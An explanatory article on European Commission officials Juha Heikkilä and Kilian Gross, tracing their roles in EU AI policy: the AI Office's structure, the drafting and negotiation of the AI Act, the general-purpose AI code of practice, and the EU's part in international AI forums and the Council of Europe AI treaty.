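# Juha Heikkilä and Kilian Gross: two European Commission officials and their work on AI policy

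## Who the two officials are and where they worked

Juha Heikkilä and Kilian Gross are career officials of the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union (EU). Both worked for years on the Commission's artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Heikkilä, a linguist by training, ran a unit that funded research in robotics and AI, and later became an adviser on the international side of AI. Gross, a German lawyer, headed the unit that drafted the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. He then followed the law through negotiation and began to apply it. Both speak for the Commission in public but do not set its policy.

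### DG CONNECT and the AI Office

Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission and take its main decisions together. Under them, permanent staff work in departments called directorates-general. Heikkilä and Gross made their careers in AI at the department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT, also written DG CNECT). Its staff fund digital research, prepare laws and enforce the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*.

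A directorate-general is divided into directorates, each led by a director, and each directorate is divided into units, each led by a head of unit. The AI Office is one of these directorates, not a separate agency. In May 2024 the Commission restructured the existing Directorate A of DG CONNECT and renamed it the AI Office, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported. The Office also gained new powers. Lucilla Sioli, until then director for AI and digital industry, took charge of it. Kroet (2024) reported in Euronews that the Office was planned to have 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit.

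The AI Office started with five units. According to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, a sixth, for health and life science, was in place about a year later. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed the first unit heads. Most of the tasks were set out in the Commission's 2024 announcement, which was relayed in EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* and BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*.

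| Unit | Main task | First head |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application and enforcement of the AI Act | Kilian Gross |
| AI Safety | Risks from the most advanced models | Vacant until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment in December 2025 |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funding of research and development | Cécile Huet |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Carrying out the EU's AI strategy, encouraging the use of AI | Małgorzata Nikowska |
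| AI for Societal Good | Uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
| AI in Health and Life Science | AI in medicine and biology | Joined the structure later |

The AI Office also has two advisers alongside its units, one for science and one for international affairs. The science post was vacant for a long time, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, noted in December 2025 that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser. The Oxford professor Alessandro Abate has since taken the job, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

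The teams are small for what they have to do. In 2026, Agence Europe reported that the Office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in AI Safety. Politis reported a total of 71 for the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, which would leave roughly 30 in Regulation and Compliance, the unit Gross used to run. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offered about 40 more contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows.

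A head of unit runs a team, divides up the work, drafts texts and represents the Commission in meetings with governments and companies. The drafts then go up through the director and the director-general, and a proposal for a law needs the agreement of the commissioners. For example, Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT, signed a letter to the member states about national authorities and penalties under the AI Act, and offered Gross, a member of "my services", as a contact for questions. An adviser runs no unit and has influence of a less formal kind, which rests on giving advice and representing the Commission abroad. Neither a head of unit nor an adviser can bind the Commission to a position, but whoever writes the first draft of a 100-page law makes many small choices that no commissioner will look at.

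### The AI Act and the trilogue

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) bases most of its duties on how an AI system is used. It has four main groups of rules. The first bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The second allows high-risk systems only if they meet certain requirements. A system counts as high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The third, on transparency, requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with a machine and that deepfakes be labelled. The fourth covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are used in products such as ChatGPT. Their providers have duties however the model is later used, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must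 also deal with what the Act calls systemic risks, including cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over the AI.

These rules take effect in stages. The dates below reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans |
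| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Labelling duties for systems already on the market before August; new bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for standalone high-risk systems |
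| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, systems that a provider builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Fines for a banned use can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis. Fines for other breaches can reach €15 million or 3%.

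The Commission proposes such a law but cannot pass it. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve the same text. Each first works out its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues, to agree on a common text, which goes back to Parliament and the Council for a formal vote. The Commission has no vote in the trilogues, but its officials wrote the draft and can explain why a clause is there, warn that a change will conflict with another article, and offer compromise wording.

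Because these negotiations take place behind closed doors, it is hard to tell what a particular official achieved. An outsider can compare the Commission's draft with the final law and see what changed, but can seldom find out who suggested the change. The details that become public tend to come from politicians afterwards. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI omnibus, spoke at a 2026 conference about the pressure on the EU institutions during that trilogue, according to IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

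### Juha Heikkilä

Heikkilä has a doctorate in linguistics from Cambridge. At the University of Helsinki, he did research in computational and corpus linguistics, which use computers and large collections of text to study language. He joined the Commission in 1998. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, he rose within a single unit from project officer to deputy head in 2008 and head in May 2014. By then it was the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit.

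The unit mainly funded research. The Commission had funded a programme on cognitive systems, robotics and AI since 2004, and Aarhus University's *Juha Heikkilä* put its annual budget in recent years at €70–80 million. In 2014 the Commission added a partnership with the robotics industry and promised it up to €700 million until 2020. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Juha Heikkilä*, the unit was also responsible for developing and coordinating the Commission's activities in AI, and Knowledge4Innovation's *Juha Heikkilä* described it as the unit that developed Commission policy in the field. AI was still mostly a research subject in Brussels in the mid-2010s, so it made sense for the unit that funded the research to handle policy too.

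Heikkilä later stepped down as head of the unit and became adviser for artificial intelligence in DG CONNECT, responsible for developing the international dimension of the EU's AI strategy. The date is uncertain, but the OECD's *Juha Heikkilä* suggests he moved around 2020 or 2021. It credits the unit under his leadership with part of the Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, and adds that he "was setting up" a new partnership for AI, data and robotics, which started in 2021.

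It is also unclear whether Heikkilä is still adviser. The OECD profile is undated, and its heading still gives his old title of head of unit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists an international affairs adviser but doesn't name them. That post closely matches the work the OECD describes, and someone already held it in June 2024, when Agence Europe reported that only the scientific adviser and the head of AI Safety were missing.

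### Kilian Gross

Gross came to AI much later, from the law. He worked in the German private sector before joining the Commission in 1999. His first post there was in the Legal Service, its in-house legal department. From February 2010 to 2015, he was deputy head, and for a time acting head, of a unit that coordinated general energy policy in the Directorate-General for Energy, according to Digital SME.

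In November 2015 Gross joined the cabinet of Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner then responsible for digital policy and later for the budget and staff. A cabinet is a commissioner's personal team of advisers, and its members work closer to politics than officials in a department do. Gross first handled research, the data economy and e-commerce. As Oettinger's portfolio changed, Gross's files came to include personnel and the fight against fraud. According to the European Commission's *Daily News* (2025), he guided the revision of the law on OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

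Gross began working on AI on 16 January 2020, when he became head of Unit A/2 in DG CONNECT, according to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*. The unit developed and coordinated AI policy, and later drafted the AI Act. Gross also led the legal team behind the European Chips Act, a law to strengthen semiconductor production in Europe. He stayed at A/2 when the AI Office took shape, and from 16 June 2024 it was the Regulation and Compliance unit, according to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*. Its core task was now to implement the AI Act. By November 2025 he was also deputy director of the AI Office.

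He no longer works on AI regulation, including the AI Act. On 25 November 2025 the Commission appointed him to lead DG CONNECT's Directorate C as director for enabling and emerging technologies. He oversees the EU's supercomputing programme and its quantum strategy, and his team is preparing a revision of the Chips Act, so he still works on technology that AI depends on.

The European Commission's announcement left the exact date of Gross's move open, and MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025), published a day later, gave no date. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker's biography for a 2025 conference on brain research, already gives his new title and describes his work at the AI Office in the past tense. He therefore probably changed jobs before the end of that year, though conference organisers sometimes print a title early. On 19 December,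 Bertuzzi wrote that a recent departure, which may be Gross's, would bring more changes at the top of the Office.

No source confirms who succeeded him at Regulation and Compliance. The European Commission did not name the unit's head when it sought new staff for the unit in July 2026, and its web page on the Office gives no names.

### Two units and the Coordinated Plan

Biographies of both men credit their units with work on the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence. The plan, dated December 2018, is an agreement between the Commission and the member states, not a law, to support AI in Europe and align national AI policies. According to the OECD profile, the unit that Heikkilä led was "instrumental in developing" both the plan and the EU's 2018 AI strategy. According to *Kilian Gross*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank for technology policy, Gross's unit "developed" the plan.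 The later CV from ZEW, a German economic research institute, describes a smaller role, in which the unit "updated" the plan in 2021, when the AI Act was proposed, and was carrying it out.

Gross cannot have led work on the original plan, which appeared thirteen months before he took over the unit. The unit may still have worked on it before he arrived. The ITIF biography gives A/2 an older name, Technologies and Systems for Digitizing Industry, and older duties, including setting up centres to help firms adopt digital technology. A plan to spread AI through the economy would have concerned such a unit as much as Heikkilä's. The two claims are compatible if both units worked on the text in 2018, which the word "instrumental" allows.

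A/2 became the unit for AI policy development and coordination, and by 2021 it was responsible for the Coordinated Plan. No source describes a formal handover or explains why the work moved. Most likely, it moved because the Commission was by then preparing a law, which suited a unit led by a lawyer better than one that gave out research grants. The tasks moved again in 2024, when the new AI Innovation and Policy Coordination unit, under Nikowska, took on the EU's AI strategy and Gross's unit kept the regulation. The Coordinated Plan presumably went with the strategy.

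ZEW attributes the drafting of the 2020 White Paper to Gross's unit, while the OECD profile credits Heikkilä's unit with a large part in the "ecosystem of excellence", the half of the paper about research, investment and uptake. The other half set out options for regulation and led to the AI Act. Gross had been in the job for five weeks when the paper came out.

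## Kilian Gross and the drafting, negotiation and first application of the AI Act

### The White Paper and the consultation

Gross's unit built on the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts that advised the Commission, when it wrote the White Paper in those five weeks, according to ZEW. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, described the panel as dominated by industry and said that large technology companies had lobbied during the early drafting to be allowed to assess their own high-risk systems.

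The White Paper proposed binding requirements only for high-risk AI. According to *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the German think tank cep, one reason was that a biased AI system can do more harm than a biased person, because software is not subject to the social controls that restrain people.

The Commission then held a public consultation, which received 1,215 responses between February and June 2020, according to Scalzo (2021), a colleague of Gross at DG CONNECT. Citizens sent 406 of them, businesses 352, civil society groups 160 and academia 152. Around 90% of respondents worried that AI would breach fundamental rights, and only 3% thought existing law fully sufficient. They agreed less on the remedy. According to Wahl, in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, 42.5% wanted to confine new rules to high-risk applications and 30.6% were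 sceptical of that limit. The Commission kept the limit, which is the central idea of the law, although it lacked majority support in the consultation. The respondents were self-selected, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

### The 2021 proposal and Gross's case for it

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Brookings' *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules* describes the proposal's main novelty as a check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. The White Paper had already announced this check.

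Gabriele Mazzini, who led the team working on the Act, explained its design at a Geneva event in April 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). The drafters borrowed the method the EU uses for toys, machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer shows that the product meets the common requirements, puts the CE mark on it and can then sell it in every member state. For AI, the requirements include data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Standalone systems needed a different technique because no existing product law classified them. The drafters fixed broad areas such as employment and migration in the law and listed specific uses under each area in an annex. The Commission can update the list of uses without a new law, but it cannot change the areas.

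Two weeks after publication, on 5 May 2021, Gross defended the proposal at an online panel of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. *Event Recap* (Mueller, 2021) quotes him as saying that "about 80 to 85 percent of AI does not need significant regulation", but gives no basis for the figure. He justified regulating the rest by arguing that AI systems are opaque, hard to predict, hard to explain and dependent on large amounts of data, and that people could therefore lose remedies they have offline. He wanted one set of rules for all sectors because separate national or industry rules would split the market.

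Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft objected to the requirement that training data be "error-free" and "complete", which she doubted any dataset could satisfy. She also pointed out that developers often have to trade accuracy against fairness, while the draft required both. Mueller recorded no answer from Gross on either point. Gross told panelists who were worried about small firms that the requirements were streamlined, that the law made clear who was liable, and that a small company could advertise its product as certified trustworthy.

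Gross also told the panel that the law was meant more to create a general approach to trustworthy and ethical AI than to solve a single-market problem. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, promptly cited this as a reason to give the file to his preferred committee, Legal Affairs. Mazzini later called the Act "a classic internal market legislation". The two descriptions are closer than they sound, since the Act uses the tools of product law to protect rights. But Voss's reaction shows that an official's choice of words could affect who in Parliament worked on the text.

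On 30 September 2021 Gross presented the proposal to Parliament's special committee on AI. His slides, *Artificial intelligence, the EU data strategy and the Digital Compass* (Gross, 2021), summed up the law in five short headings, including "Light but effective requirements". The rest of the presentation covered the Coordinated Plan, two laws on access to data, and the EU's digital targets, such as having 75% of companies use cloud services, AI or big data. He presented regulation as one part of a programme to spread the technology.

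### Gross, Mazzini and the question of who drafted the Act

Mueller introduced Gross as one of the law's lead authors. EBRAINS credits him with drafting the proposal "with his team", while IAPP credits the unit. But in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview for the business school IESE, Samila introduced Mazzini as the Act's "chief architect and lead author". The host of the Geneva event also called Mazzini its architect.

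These descriptions are compatible if Gross ran the unit responsible for the proposal and Mazzini led the team that worked out its articles. The team was probably part of Gross's unit, though no source states this outright.

Judging by the dates, the earliest ideas are more likely to have come from Mazzini than from Gross. Mazzini returned to Europe in 2017 to work on policy for new technologies, and told Samila that the drafters had worried "from the very beginning, back in 2019-20" about how to write a law for a technology that would keep changing. Gross arrived only weeks before the White Paper, so he inherited the direction of the policy, but he was in charge throughout the fourteen months in which the paper's options became a legal text.

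The title "lead author" comes from interviewers and event hosts, and many people work on a Commission proposal. Scalzo's slides on the consultation still contain comments that he and another official exchanged in November 2020 about how to word the choice between a general AI law and changes to the laws for particular sectors.

### The negotiations, 2021–2023

The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Council had already drafted duties for general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes when the Czech presidency proposed that such systems meet all the high-risk requirements. That presidency ran in the second half of 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. Parliament went further in June 2023, with duties for all "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models.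 Mazzini simplified this history when he told his Geneva audience that both Parliament and the Council felt the need for rules on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT appeared.

The trilogues nearly failed over how to regulate the most powerful models. Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council wanted stricter rules for them, but on 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy refused (Bareis, 2023). The three governments favoured what they called "mandatory self-regulation". A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. By 30 November the Commission had proposed a compromise, according to a statement by the German AI Association (2023), an industry group.

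The negotiators reached a deal in early December. According to the German AI Association (2023), it set transparency duties for all providers of general-purpose models and stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The number of banned uses rose from four in the proposal to eight.

The drafters then had to decide which models posed a systemic risk, a question that Mazzini told Samila "we had to answer very quickly". They chose the amount of computing used in training because it was the only fairly clear criterion available and roughly reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A US executive order of October 2023 had used the same measure with a threshold ten times higher, and Mazzini said the order played a key role in the drafters' thinking.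 The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

The compromise proposal and the computing threshold are the clearest public signs of what the Commission's staff contributed, but neither can be traced to Gross by name. His unit was responsible for the file, so it probably worked on both. The published accounts of the talks mention governments, Parliament and "the Commission", and Mazzini spoke only of "we".

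Gross's biographies are also cautiously worded. In its biography, EBRAINS writes that he "followed the legislative negotiations" on the AI Act until its adoption, but that the legal team he led on the European Chips Act "prepared and negotiated" that proposal. The difference may mean that he was less involved in the AI Act negotiations. It may also mean little, because people in Brussels often say they are following a file when they mean they are handling it, and in ZEW's version of the biography the Chips Act team only supported the negotiations.

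### The February 2025 guidelines and the technical standards

After the AI Act was adopted, the unit's main work shifted from drafting the law to explaining it. According to IAPP, the unit prepared guidance and further legal acts to implement the law, and supported the writing of codes of practice and technical standards.

The first major guidance documents came out in February 2025. Taylor Wessing (2025) dates the guidelines on banned practices to 4 February, two days after the bans began to apply, and those on what counts as an AI system to 6 February. The firm also notes that the second document does not distinguish AI systems from general-purpose models. The distinction matters because different duties apply to each and, in many cases, a different authority is in charge.

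Standards are taking even longer. The Act's high-risk requirements are general, so companies need more precise specifications to know how accurate or well documented their systems must be. In the EU, private standardisation bodies write these specifications at the Commission's request. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission made its first request for AI in 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and another in 2025. In the same slides, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as part of the later Digital Omnibus on AI.

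Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, about how open this process was. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in adopting AI standards, and the Commission replied formally. Mazzini told Samila that the law is fairly general and relies on standards so that engineers can keep developing their own solutions. A weakness of this design, which the complaint touches on, is that unelected members of technical committees decide much of what the law requires in practice.

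### The making of the code of practice

Standards take years to develop, and rules for general-purpose models were needed sooner. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the technology policy think tank interface, explains that the Act therefore provided for a code of practice to be used until standards are ready.

Gross discussed how this might work at a debate in Brussels on 24 April 2024, which ZEW organised and described in *Artificial Intelligence Needs to Be Secure*. The topic was adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a model into unwanted behaviour. The ZEW economist Dominik Rehse wanted independent outsiders to do the testing and developers to pay more for each error found, to give developers a reason to build safer models from the start. Olga Nowicka of OpenAI asked for flexibility and protection of company secrets. Gross conceded that the Act was abstract but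 said the Commission had clear ideas. The AI Office would be able to order adversarial tests and judge the results, and might request direct access to models. He also wanted civil society to be able to take part.

The AI Office opened the drafting process five months later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Online opening session with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
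| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Planned date for the final code, missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on assessing risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them internally. After each draft they collected comments and revised the text. The third draft had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

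The final code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission promised that companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way.

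The AI Office organised all this and worked on two companion documents: a template for the public summary of training data, and guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover. It is difficult to tell which of its units did what. IAPP describes the regulation unit as "supporting the development of codes of practice", and the unit's normal work included guidance on the law's scope. The AI Safety unit's remit matches the Safety and Security chapter, but no public source describes what the unit contributed. The unit had no permanent head throughout the drafting period. The EU AI Office (2025) listed coordination of the code among the priorities of the Office as a whole.

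#### Complaints about access and late changes

The best-documented complaint is about unequal access. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model providers had been able to meet the working group chairs in dedicated workshops, while other participants mostly had to vote on questions with emojis in an online tool. Kroet (2025) covered the complaint in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* and included a reply from Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels".

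That reply is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft. There, the Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member state representatives, but mentioned only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and companies that build on the models to additional ones. The Commission denied that there was a difference, when it could have argued that the firms bound by the rules know most about how the models work and need more detailed discussions.

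The complaints grew as the code neared completion. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access to the final stage of drafting (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). The two campaign groups raised a separate concern with the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest in the drafting (Table.Briefings, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). After publication, several members of Parliament who had worked on the Act protested in a letter that public transparency measures had been removed at the last minute. They wrote that Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

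A letter from civil society groups, published as 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also criticised the third draft for moving risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, into an appendix of voluntary measures. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final code, though he also signed the protest letter.

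Companies complained for the opposite reason. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. CCIA Europe, the trade association for large technology firms, described the final code as a disproportionate burden in *AI Act* (2025) and complained of months of delays. It had a point about timing, since providers had about three weeks between the final code and the start of their legal duties. When the code came out, the Commission had also not yet published its guidelines on who counted as a provider.

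Companies disliked the text's content and the timetable. Campaigners claimed that companies had better access, and the Commission's own documents support that claim, so criticism from both sides does not prove that the text was balanced. The leading developers mostly accepted the result. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as signatories of the safety chapter, but not Meta.

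### From the law's design to help for companies

In 2021 Gross mostly explained why Europe needed a law and how it would work. By the end of 2024 he was putting innovation first. *A Europe's vision for AI*, his slide deck for Spain's regulatory sandbox, is undated, but its timetable points to about December 2024. It opens with a quotation from Commission president Ursula von der Leyen that Europe must now concentrate on becoming "a global leader in AI innovation". It then covers computing capacity for start-ups and a plan to spread AI in industry before turning to the AI Act, under a heading that calls it "innovation friendly".

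A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under the supervision of the authorities, who advise it on the rules. If the company follows the advice and still breaks the law, it avoids a fine. Gross said that every member state had to have at least one sandbox running by August 2026. He announced a two-year project to train national authorities and said that common EU rules for sandboxes would come by the third quarter of 2025.

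Gross's new emphasis also had a political source. He took the order of topics from von der Leyen's programme and from the instructions to her new commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, and quoted both. He had already talked about investment and uptake in 2021, so there is little reason to think that he had changed his mind about the law. But the law's share of his presentations had changed, and so had the group expected to benefit from it.

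In 2025 journalists mainly wanted to know whether the AI Act would survive. Gross told a conference on 13 May that the Commission would first try to make the Act simpler to apply. If that was not enough, it would consider "targeted changes", but it did not plan to reopen the law fundamentally, according to Politico's *EU Commission opens door for ‘targeted changes’ to AI Act* (2025). He also promised the overdue code within weeks and well before August, and it came out eight weeks later.

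On 21 May, Gross was asked whether the Act could become an international model like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He called it a "pretty compelling" example, though other countries might take some time to follow (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act still a compelling role model for regulation*). In September he gave a workshop at a Berlin summit of the German digital association Bitkom. The programme does not list the workshop's subject.

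His position on changes to the Act did not last long in that form. By 26 May a Commission spokesperson was saying that all options were open, according to Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025). The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November, the same month it moved Gross to his new post, and the EU legislators reached a political agreement on the amendments in May 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026).

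## Juha Heikkilä and the EU's position in international AI forums

While Gross worked on the AI Act, Heikkilä represented the Commission in international talks. He explained their purpose on 26 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, which is open to governments, companies and civil society. He shared the panel with officials from India and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and with representatives of Meta and the consultancy EY.

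### Two reasons for taking part

According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), Heikkilä gave two reasons for the EU's presence in so many talks. First, the EU wanted to promote its aims, above all a "global level playing field" for trustworthy AI, since many of the problems AI raises cross borders. Second, it wanted every declaration and statement to be compatible with its strategy and law, so that its international commitments would not conflict with its own rules.

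The two aims can conflict. The easiest way to make a text compatible with a detailed law is to keep the text vague, and a vague text does little to spread the EU's approach.

Heikkilä named these forums:

| Forum | What it does on AI |
|---|---|
| G7 | Seven large industrial democracies, joined by the EU. It ran the Hiroshima Process of 2023, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A "friends" group brings in other countries |
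| G20 | Brings the G7 countries together with other large economies such as China, India and Brazil |
| OECD | Wrote the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019, tracks national policies and publishes companies' reports under the Hiroshima code |
| Global Partnership on AI | Connects governments with experts. The EU was a founding member in 2020, and the partnership joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 |
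| Network of AI safety institutes | Links the public bodies that test advanced models |
| AI summits | Bring leaders and companies together to discuss AI and issue a declaration. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted them |
| United Nations | Adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The EU takes part through its member states |

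Heikkilä was also a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, according to the OECD's *Juha Heikkilä*.

### The AI Office and the safety institutes

The EU belongs to the network of safety institutes but has no separate institute. Heikkilä compared the AI Office with the institutes in 2024 at an event of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. ITU's *AI Governance Day* paraphrases him as saying that the Office had a much broader scope because it also dealt with research, innovation, AI deployment and international engagement. Sioli described a similarly wide remit in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, and added that her staff paid particular attention to technology for the Global South.

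Heikkilä was right about the breadth, but the AI Office and the American institute differ more in legal power. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with their developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among these developers. The AI Office can enforce binding rules on the same companies.

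A broad remit also doesn't mean that an office can do much testing. Only the AI Office's AI Safety unit closely resembles a national institute, and on safety the bodies do similar work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) found that the AI Office and the British institute had overlapping mandates, and suggested that they develop standards together and coordinate some of their evaluations.

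### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Heikkilä's list left out the Council of Europe, where the EU's concern for compatibility had its most visible effect. It is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states that include all EU countries. In 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Council of Europe began work on the first binding international treaty on AI, with the United States, Canada and Japan among the observers.

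The treaty committee first met in April 2022. At its second meeting, in September, the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the treaty with the AI Act, according to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022). The request stopped EU countries from negotiating individually until the Commission had a mandate to speak for them, and the committee put off its November meeting until January. The Commission received its mandate on 21 November. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) concludes from interviews with participants that Commission officials slowed the talks on purpose. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

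Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, objected that the pause would make people outside the EU wait longer for protection, since the AI Act would mostly not apply to them. It also saw the treaty as a chance to make up for weak human rights protection in the draft Act. The delay turned out to be modest, and negotiators finished the treaty in March 2024, three months after the political deal on the AI Act. The pause had a more lasting effect on the treaty because the EU settled its own law first, and that law then limited what the Commission could accept.

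Once it had a mandate, the Commission negotiated for all EU countries and, with the United States, dominated the talks. It got several ideas from the AI Act into the text, including duties that depend on the level of risk, notices for people who deal with an AI system, and regulatory sandboxes. Two other questions were much harder to settle.

The first was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, and Canada, Japan and Britain backed that position. The American position won, but the Commission secured a requirement that each state explain, when it ratifies, how it will deal with the private sector.

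It was American officials who wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because countries that disregard human rights, such as China, would then have to accept limits on their security services in order to join. The Commission had no mandate for that, because the member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act. The Commission kept to its position, and the treaty excludes national security.

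Civil society groups said that these gaps would make the treaty little more than symbolic law. Hoxtell also expects the gaps to make it less effective. The Commission is more responsible for the national security gap than for the one on companies, which it opposed unsuccessfully. But it had also decided early on that wide participation mattered more than a strict text. The AI Act already bound companies in the EU's own market, so this choice put people there at less risk than people in countries without such a law. The concession also achieved less than the negotiators had hoped. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

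Critics also complained about secrecy, because governments kept civil society and companies out of the group that drafted the text. The Commission first favoured an open process, but gave way when some EU countries sided with Britain and the United States.

In June 2025 the Commission asked the member states to approve the treaty. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), only the EU would become a party, and it would carry out the treaty solely through the AI Act and other existing EU law. An attached declaration would extend the treaty's principles to private companies in the EU. The Commission would seek 27 votes in the treaty's governing conference, one for each member state. If it failed to get them, it would propose that the member states join too.

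This arrangement takes the demand for compatibility to its limit, since the treaty would require almost nothing of the EU that EU law did not already require. It also ties the EU's implementation of the treaty to the AI Act's timetable, and the rules for standalone high-risk systems, which cover many of the uses that matter most for human rights, have been postponed.

It is not known which officials negotiated. Hoxtell interviewed one Commission representative without naming them, and does not connect Heikkilä or Gross with the talks. The subject was close to both men's jobs, but that is not enough to credit either with the result.

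### The argument for fewer forums

At the Internet Governance Forum, Heikkilä described the international landscape as "almost chaotic" in some respects, though he admitted to exaggerating a little. He thought the growing number of events and initiatives was "not necessarily sustainable in the long run". He welcomed the merger of the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's work because the two had used overlapping groups of experts. He said the partnership now had a clearer purpose and that the OECD's structures gave it more weight. He supported the UN's planned dialogue on AI governance but wanted it held alongside existing UN events, as the Global Digital Compact provided, and did not want it to repeat work done elsewhere.

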